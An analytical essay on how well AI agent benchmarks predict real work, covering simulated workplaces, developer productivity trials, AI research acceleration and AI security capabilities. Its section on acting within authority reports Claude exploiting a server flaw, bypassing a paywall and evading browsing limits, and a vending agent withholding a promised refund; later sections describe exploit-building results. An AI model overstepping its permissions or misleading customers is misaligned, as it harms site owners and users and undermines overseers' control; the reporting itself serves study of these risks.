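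People may also object to an AI approaching them at all. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion exposes people to the messages without asking whether they consider the practice legitimate. An office agent could also have advantages, such as remembering every objection a colleague has raised. The persuasion experiments can't show whether such advantages outweigh the disadvantages.

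### Simulated colleagues and simulated shops

Some researchers have added other people to the tests by having language models play them. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a software company with 175 tasks in areas such as engineering, project management and finance. The agent works with the company's code, files and chat system, and has to get some of the information it needs from simulated colleagues. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on it, each of these tasks has several checkpoints, so an agent gets partial credit for unfinished work. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, completed 24% of the tasks and scored 34.4% with partial credit.

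A more recent suite, ClawMark, has 100 tasks that run over several working days and cover 13 professional fields. GPT-5.4 led with 55.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 54.9, according to Clauday's *ClawMark Says Frontier Models Top Out at 55 on Coworker Tasks*.

Sotopia, a role-play environment from 2023, comes closer to office politics. It gives two characters private and sometimes conflicting goals, as in a price negotiation, and lets them talk. A judge scores each character on seven dimensions, including whether it reached its goal, kept its secrets and preserved the relationship. Scoring the relationship separately matters because a negotiator can get a good price but lose the supplier. But when models play both characters and judge the result, the scores measure only how models behave with each other.

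Other tests ask an agent to run a business instead of completing a single task. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays fees for a simulated vending machine. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year in the second version of the test. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes EnterpriseArena, in which an agent tries to keep a company solvent through 132 months of an abstract financial model. The paper argues that most workplace benchmarks avoid such long periods by "shrinking the horizon until a company becomes a task".

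Real customers can be harder to deal with than simulated ones. In the original Vending-Bench, a formula determined what customers bought, so they didn't haggle. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes below cost, and the shop lost money. Newer models and better tools largely stopped the losses in a second trial, though staff could still talk the agent into bad ideas. The trials are too small, and the models too old, to show how well current agents would do.

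Two studies using τ-bench, a suite in which an agent handles customer service requests, show how simulated users differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the real people. They gave more information at the start, pushed back less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably.

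These differences can raise or lower an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with results from real users, simulations overestimated agents on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated them on hard ones. Simulated users were also a poorer substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American English. Such tests can still compare agents quickly and cheaply, but they are least convincing for office politics, where the difficulty comes from stubborn people who have their own reasons.

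### Acting within one's authority

An agent that can't get permission may act without it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude did this on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool.

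IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send a local police department a tip about a homicide, which began "I may have information regarding this case." In another case, Claude requested a token to query a dashboard of Georgia vote counts whose data is normally sold. No one had authorised this, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, though the counts were public totals and Claude did not touch voters' records.

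Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The cases show that Claude has bypassed site limits but not how often, because the published examples don't include a count of the runs in which it respected them.

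Suppose a suite asked for the vote totals in Georgia and compared the agent's answer with the correct totals. An agent that got around the fee would pass, while one that stopped to ask whether to pay would fail. Training on this task would therefore reward getting around the fee. Vending-Bench has the same weakness because it scores the final bank balance. In one run, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send it, which left more money in the account.

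A suite can record harm as well as completion, as WorkBench does for its 690 office tasks, such as sending emails. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks in 2024 and took unintended harmful actions in 26%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 98% and caused harm in 1.9%. The models that completed the most tasks also caused the least harm.

The same figures show that failures are now rare, but the remaining ones are more likely to be harmful. Styles and Miller sort each result into correct, failed but harmless, or harmful. Fewer than half of GPT-4's failures were harmful, compared with nearly all of Fable 5's, because harmless failures had almost disappeared.

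Agents find it harder to respect limits that nobody states. *BARC-Bench* (2026) consists of 110 harmless-sounding office requests, and the agent has to find or infer the restrictions from the workplace's records. The safest model, GPT-6 Astra, broke a restriction at least once in five attempts on 27.3% of the tasks. It therefore broke restrictions in at least 5.5% of all attempts, and in more if it did so repeatedly on the same tasks.

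A written test of workplace rules doesn't establish whether an agent will follow them. *SEAM* (2026) showed models the same screens they would see as agents and asked whether to proceed or stop. On harmful tasks where a model had answered "stop", it went ahead anyway when acting as an agent in 16% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. More reasoning reduced the rate, in one model from 62% to 16%.

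*Workerville* (2026) draws on research into why employees harm their organisations or colleagues, and treats supervisors, peer norms and past experience as influences on an agent's behaviour. If these affect agents as much as they affect people, an agent that respects limits when working alone in a container might ignore them when working with colleagues who do.

### Deadlines, waiting and choosing the moment

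There is much less evidence on timing. Most suites use a time limit only as a cutoff, so an agent that finishes a Terminal-Bench task in ten minutes gets the same score as one that takes seven hours. At work, a rough total at 8:55 may be worth more than an exact one at noon if finance needs it by nine. Agents' speed should help them meet deadlines, but suites rarely test whether they hand in imperfect work when being on time matters more.

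Waiting is even harder to test, because an agent in a typical container gains nothing by waiting. Simulated businesses do have a calendar, but some runs of the original Vending-Bench collapsed after the agent misread a delivery schedule and acted as if goods had arrived when they hadn't. Opus 4.6's later profits suggest that newer models handle this better, but profits also depend on prices and bargaining. ClawMark's scores don't isolate timing either, because an agent can fail a task that lasts several days for many other reasons.

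Task designers could script some kinds of news. For example, a message could arrive halfway through the billing job saying that finance is closing the accounts early, and the grader could check whether the agent postpones its change. *MiniCorp* observes that even realistic benchmarks of professional assignments have no "evolving world", so an agent never has to notice that events have made its earlier plan wrong.

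The covert persuasion experiment measured a larger effect among people who had a conversation suited to the subject shortly before the final survey. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations for those who had one within 24 hours, 0.059 for those who had one within seven days, and 0.034 overall. Arguments may therefore have the most effect just before a decision. But the participants' own behaviour determined who was in each group, so Velez and colleagues warn against treating the differences as causal. To measure the value of timing, researchers would have to keep the message the same and randomly vary when the agent sends it, which neither persuasion study did.

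## Do scores predict results in real software and AI research?

Suite scores should predict real results best in software and AI research, because most of the tasks come from those fields. Evaluators and companies have also measured what happens when people in those fields use agents for their own work, so the scores can be tested against real results.

### A trial that found a slowdown

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do in large, mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI where they expected it to help, and differences between the tasks could have been mistaken for the effect of AI. When AI was allowed, most developers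 used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The best models of the time had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, but this didn't mean they would save people time in the trial. The suite records how often an agent finishes a task alone, while the trial timed people who had to write instructions, wait for the output and correct it, in code they already knew well. Someone who can make a repair in an hour gains little from a draft that takes most of an hour to check.

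The models in the trial are long out of date, so the 19% result is historical. The developers' mistaken belief still matters because several newer claims about AI's effect on research rely on people's reports of their own speed.

### Why the second trial is hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. In February, METR (2026) published the raw results with a warning not to rely on them. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI than without it, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

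The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and one compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking". Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Even a few missing tasks of this kind can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine four-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5% each, and one 20-hour task that AI shortens to two hours. If the developer submits only the nine shorter tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5%. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 36, a saving of 35%.

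Unfinished work biases the result in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks make work without AI look faster than it was. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

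METR concludes that AI probably sped these developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, and that its estimate is likely a lower bound. It calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change. Assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI would stop them from holding back tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part.

The effect looks larger when measured by the amount of code merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

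### What agents finish at OpenAI

Companies can also record how often agents succeed at the jobs their own staff give them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described such a record for its research organisation, and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated it on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help in 46% of cases in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

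Averages like these hide large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Although both kinds of work are technical and done entirely on a computer, no single score for AI research could have predicted both rates.

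The reported success rates depend on how OpenAI defines success. For the September report, an AI agent classified each session, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes from the success rates. If the agent labels 20 of 100 tasks uncertain and 37 of the other 80 successful, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures, so the two reports' success rates aren't directly comparable.

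Researchers also changed what they delegate. The September report shows agents doing more of every kind of work between January and August, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. If researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, an increase in monitoring from 20% to 40% of the work would raise overall success from 36% to 47% even if the agents didn't improve. But researchers also delegated higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI warns that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

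Counting only tasks completed without help is also a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If the same were true in October, the 35% that agents finished alone would mean that more than 70% were finished in total, with or without help.

### Is the gap really 33-fold?

Naam compares suites with company data, using these OpenAI figures and similar ones that Google has begun to publish with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The ratios between horizons extrapolated from Epoch index scores and the companies' own, for matching models at 80% success, are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. With the estimated frontier on 1 September instead of matching models, the benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, and the ratios are 133 and 177. AI 2027, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, gives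 ratios of 111 and 114.

Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Multiplying those by the matched models' ratios of 33 and 41 gives benchmark horizons of six to seven hours. METR's November finding that the best models can finish about a working week of checkable work suggests a similar level. If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the usual ratio of about five between the 50% and 80% horizons would put the 80% horizon near eight hours. The 26.7-hour figure therefore looks high, and the ratios of 33 and 41 are the better ones to examine.

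OpenAI's two bands offer a rough check on Naam's figure of 12 minutes. Suppose every task sits at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, at 2 hours 50 minutes or 5 hours 40 minutes. A METR-style curve fitted to the October success rates has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure. A curve fitted to the March rates has a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

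By this estimate, OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam can therefore be right that the 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecast, even though success on longer tasks has at least doubled. The gap between benchmarks and company work is also smaller at the 50% horizon than at the 80% horizon, at roughly 15-fold for the matched OpenAI models. But the estimate fits a curve to only two points, and changing the 35% figure by one percentage point in either direction moves October's 80% horizon to 13 or 20 minutes.

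#### Whose time?

METR timed people on many of its tasks but estimated the length of most of the longest ones. OpenAI based its bands entirely on estimates of how long a person would take. The kind of person matters as much as the accuracy of the estimate. METR's times come from people who are new to the code, and in its small experiment on hidden context, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

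If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, a task that takes them 12 minutes might take an outsider between one and 3.6 hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between about sevenfold and twofold. If the estimates already describe an outsider, this correction doesn't apply.

#### Tasks that nobody could do

METR writes its tasks so that the instructions give enough information to solve them, and a strong enough agent should be able to pass nearly all of them. In real research, though, a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. Naam discusses this objection and two others: the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, and Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Such a lead could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, but not the ratios for matched models.

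Impossible tasks lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% horizon. The table shows this for the agent in the earlier worked example when some tasks of every length are impossible. Without impossible tasks, that agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes.

| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h | 24 min |
| 5% | 1 h 46 min | 17 min |
| 10% | 1 h 33 min | 11 min |
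| 15% | 1 h 19 min | 5 min |
| 20% | 1 h 6 min | none |

If 20% of tasks are impossible, an agent can reach an 80% success rate only by completing all the others, which would happen only on the very shortest tasks. The share of impossible requests at OpenAI and Google is unknown, but even a modest share would matter. If 10% are impossible and outsiders take five times as long as insiders, correcting for both reduces the 33-fold gap by a factor of about 11, to threefold.

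#### What people choose to delegate

Task selection could widen or narrow the gap. Researchers may keep the hardest problems for themselves, which would make agents look better than they are. But trying an agent takes little effort, so researchers may also hand over jobs they expect it to fail at. In METR's second trial, developers withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most, whereas OpenAI researchers have the most reason to delegate those tasks. The two sources could therefore be biased in opposite directions.

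The corrections weaken the ratio as evidence that METR has misjudged what models can do. But they don't help a manager predict how often an agent will finish a job alone, because real jobs include unfamiliar code and impossible requests. For that purpose, Naam is right to prefer the companies' records to an extrapolated horizon.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic has not released task data as detailed as OpenAI's, but it publishes an index of who leads its AI research and development. Claude's share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on ratings by Claude.

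The main outside evidence concerns how fast Anthropic's models improve. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR staff.

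The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

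When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could show a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and no other change in pace. Adding the unreleased models makes a lasting change in pace more plausible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted the chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matches the data well.

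#### How much of the gain comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this estimate is subjective and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up.

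The main rival explanation comes from nostalgebraist, who suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused the doubling at Anthropic, as it had at OpenAI about a year earlier. If coding agents had caused a separate doubling, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it originally did, and it isn't. This argument fits the public scores. METR, which also saw private data on reinforcement learning, rejected the argument and may have had good grounds, but outsiders can't tell.

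The assessment can't establish that suite scores predict success in real research, because its main public measure of progress is a set of benchmark scores. It shows that these scores rose faster at a company whose staff use agents heavily. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the best models have less and less room to improve on them.

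The index nevertheless influences decisions about safety. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress in capabilities. In August, the company wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that, according to METR's calculations, one leading indicator in the private version of that document implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The benchmark data alone can't settle whether they had, because estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9.

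### How unreliable agents can speed up research

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work. Suppose a task takes the researcher *h* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the researcher spends *c* hours writing the instructions and checking the result. If the researcher redoes every failed task from the beginning, the expected time is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*h*

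Delegating a task saves time on average when instructions and checking take less time than the success rate multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. For a three-hour task, at OpenAI's October success rate of 46%, delegation saves time if instructions and checking take less than 83 minutes. At the March rate of 23%, the limit was 41 minutes.

If instructions and checking take half an hour, the expected time in October is about 2 hours 7 minutes, a saving of 29%. If the researcher also spends 20 minutes correcting each failed attempt, and half of those attempts then succeed, the expected time falls to about an hour and a half. If instructions and checking take 90 minutes and the researcher makes no corrections, delegating makes the work slightly slower. The same agent can therefore help one person and slow down another, depending on how quickly each can recognise a bad result.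 This may partly explain the slowdown in 2025, when weaker models were helping people who could do the work quickly themselves.

Researchers also run agents in parallel. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. A researcher who starts four attempts and keeps one still gets the work done, despite the low success rate per attempt. But running time measures activity, not quality, as The Rundown AI notes, and OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' judgement.

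Some of the extra output is work that people would not have done otherwise. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff now try far more ideas because they no longer have to spend a day or two programming each one. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although available computing power had also grown. The September report also has some evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier, namely that fewer researchers were coming to office hours for help with their experiments and one team had stopped holding office hours.

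Estimates of the overall benefit differ widely. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If output rises in proportion to headcount, that answer implies that the agents make the team at least 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal Slack polls, which METR treats as very loose evidence. Such self-reports can be unreliable, since the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

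#### From faster researchers to faster progress

A large speed-up for individuals should produce a much smaller one for the company, because research also needs computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to the speed-up in labour it would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

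Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, their rate of improvement has to rise by a factor of more than two. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three. The next step assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × compute)

With the same compute, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

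The result depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and compute. The same two-to-threefold gain would take only three to five times the labour if labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, but 10 to 39 times if it were 0.3.

A tenfold speed-up would also have to extend to nearly everything researchers do. If a tenth of their work still took as long as before, they could work at most ten times as fast, even if the rest took no time. OpenAI's agents fail at three quarters of inference coding tasks when they work alone, and very little of what they write is planning. Human steering may make up for much of this, and Anthropic's agents may be better. If neither is true, the speed-up in labour is probably well below ten, and either labour matters more than Cotra assumes or the index overstates how much faster progress has become.

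People still make the most important choices. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs of this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that the early answer from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test, is "No". Interviewees at OpenAI said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

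## Do security scores predict real attacks and defence?

An exploit uses a flaw in software to do something the owner doesn't allow. An attacker usually learns at once whether an exploit works, while an AI researcher may wait months to learn whether an experiment was worth running. Because a real exploit is as easy to check as one in a suite, scores should predict success at exploiting flaws better than they predict success at most other work. Defenders also have to decide which flaws matter, agree on repairs and get people to install them, and a program can check much less of that.

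### From puzzles to whole networks

Security suites form a rough ladder, from small puzzles to simulated company networks.

| Kind of test | What it adds | What it leaves out | A result from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | Finding and exploiting a weakness | Real software, and doubt about whether a weakness exists | Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level puzzles |
| Reproducing known flaws | Real programs | Finding the flaw without a description, and using it for anything beyond a crash | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74% on CyberGym |
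| Building exploits | Turning a flaw into access or theft | Choosing a target, and defenders | Mythos Preview exploited every flaw tested in SCONE-Bench |
| Simulated networks | Dozens of linked steps across several machines | Defenders who respond, and most of the clutter of a real network | Mythos Preview took over a whole network in 3 of 10 attempts |

SCONE-Bench consists of 405 smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, which real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The puzzles and the network come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The network, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and was still improving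 when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's test network had no active defenders, and the agent wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The researchers recorded the alerts but left them out of the score, according to AISI's paper as quoted in dgavey's Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the test can't establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

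Even a small chance of being stopped at each step could greatly reduce an attack's success rate. Suppose an agent finishes a 32-step attack 30% of the time when nobody is watching. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step, its success rate falls to 0.30 × 0.95³², or about 6%. But an attacker who doesn't care which company gets hit can look for unmonitored networks and keep trying until an attack succeeds.

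### How quickly the easier tests stopped being useful

In 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved nearly three quarters of them. On CyberGym, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% in 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 74% in early 2026. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), both CyberGym and the older Cybench puzzles were essentially saturated, so they no longer separated the best models.

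A suite can saturate well below 100%. About 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so Epoch AI treats 95% as the highest possible score. The ceiling is lower on ExploitGym, a suite of 898 real flaws in which the agent must make a program run code the agent has chosen. Its designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. If the true figure is 65%, a model that succeeds on 292 flaws scores 33% but has exploited half of the flaws that allow it.

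Saturation also confused the debate about Mythos Preview. Some people saw that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, but many of the benchmarks they used were too easy to show a difference. Some of the results also came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April.

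### What Mythos Preview was better at

To compare the models more fairly, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into an index like its general capability index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, and only one, in which models write rules for detecting attacks, is explicitly about defence. The index is therefore good evidence of a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but provides little evidence about defence.

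Evidence from real software supports this. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview often built exploits that let an attacker run any code, which earlier models rarely managed. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It had no written descriptions of those flaws to work from, so this was a harder test than those in most of the suites.

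It is less clear whether Mythos Preview is also much better at finding flaws, and no unsaturated public benchmark measures this for source code. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But the programme included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

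Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and better judging how serious each flaw is. Skill at building exploits helps reduce false alarms, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic won't release the details.

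### Two factoring records in 16 days

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to produce it. Researchers measure this difficulty by trying to factor numbers from a published list of challenges. The record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020, until Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) credits the coding agent Devin, made by Lu's employer, Cognition, while Scientific American first presented the result as going against the AI trend.

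AI's part in the second record is clearer. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips that also train AI models. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or an average of about 1,100 chips at a time. A Japanese summary of Weis's account, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), adds that Claude managed the run on up to 2,048 otherwise idle chips and did not meaningfully improve the underlying algorithm.

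The factoring work closely resembles a suite task. Weis chose the target, the software already existed, the goal was clear, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two primes that Weis (2026) published in *RSA-896*. An agent that does well at speeding up programs in a container should do well at this too. Success on those container tasks is much weaker evidence that the agent would have picked the problem itself or obtained the chips.

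AI has since contributed to the methods as well. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that agents working with cryptographers had reduced the resources needed to factor these keys and to forge signatures with them. Keys of 2,048 bits, the usual size today, are still impractical to attack. According to technews, Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with a data centre full of GPUs.

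An attacker needs only one old key that protects something valuable, but a defender has to find every old key, including those in devices that nobody has updated for years, and persuade the owners to replace them. Factoring more numbers wouldn't help the defender with either task.

### What maintainers receive

The maintainers of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, have published unusually detailed evidence about flaws found by AI. Curl has billions of installations and is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. Until early 2026, its maintainers received many AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, wrote in October that these reports had almost disappeared. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he describes recent reports as typically accurate, often with a working demonstration of the problem. AI is still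 bad at telling a security flaw from an ordinary bug and at judging how serious a flaw is, but Stenberg adds that human reporters have the same trouble.

On 5 November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 reports of security flaws. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts on them.

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
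| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's reports, 91% described real problems and 11% described security flaws. A grader that checks only whether the reported fault occurs, as CyberGym's does with crashes, would probably have accepted most of the 36 ordinary bugs. The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

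The low figure is partly due to curl having begun to set a higher bar for calling something a security flaw. Many tools had also already searched its code, so few serious flaws may have been left. Less heavily checked projects could get more valuable reports. Anthropic also doesn't say which model the scanner uses, so the result is not a direct test of Mythos. Still, the scanner was poor at telling real threats from harmless faults, which is one of the skills for which Epoch AI praised Mythos Preview.

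Users had never run into many of the problems. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes AI models trying strange combinations of options until something unexpected happens, though real applications are unlikely to use curl that way. Whether a fault matters depends on how people use the program, and a container doesn't include that information.

Curl's experience also shows how much results depend on the software around a model. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool also listed nothing. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE's system then produced 29 reports, six of which became entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. AISLE sells this system, but the six entries are public. Code may therefore still be unsafe when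 a model finds no flaws in it.

### From a report to a repair

Each report takes curl's maintainers hours or days to assess, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). At half a working day per report, the 45 reports would take 180 hours, or 36 hours for each confirmed security flaw. The reports also uncovered 36 ordinary bugs, but those might not have been the maintainers' priority. Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October 2026 records about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed. At half a day each, assessing them would occupy five people full-time. Better reports take longer because maintainers can no longer dismiss them at a glance.

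Writing the repair is often the easier part, and according to Stenberg's slides, it is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed a flaw. Some of Anthropic's proposed repairs for curl were almost exactly right, but more often people had to work through a long report and write their own. Two weeks after the reports arrived, 11 of the bugs were still unresolved.

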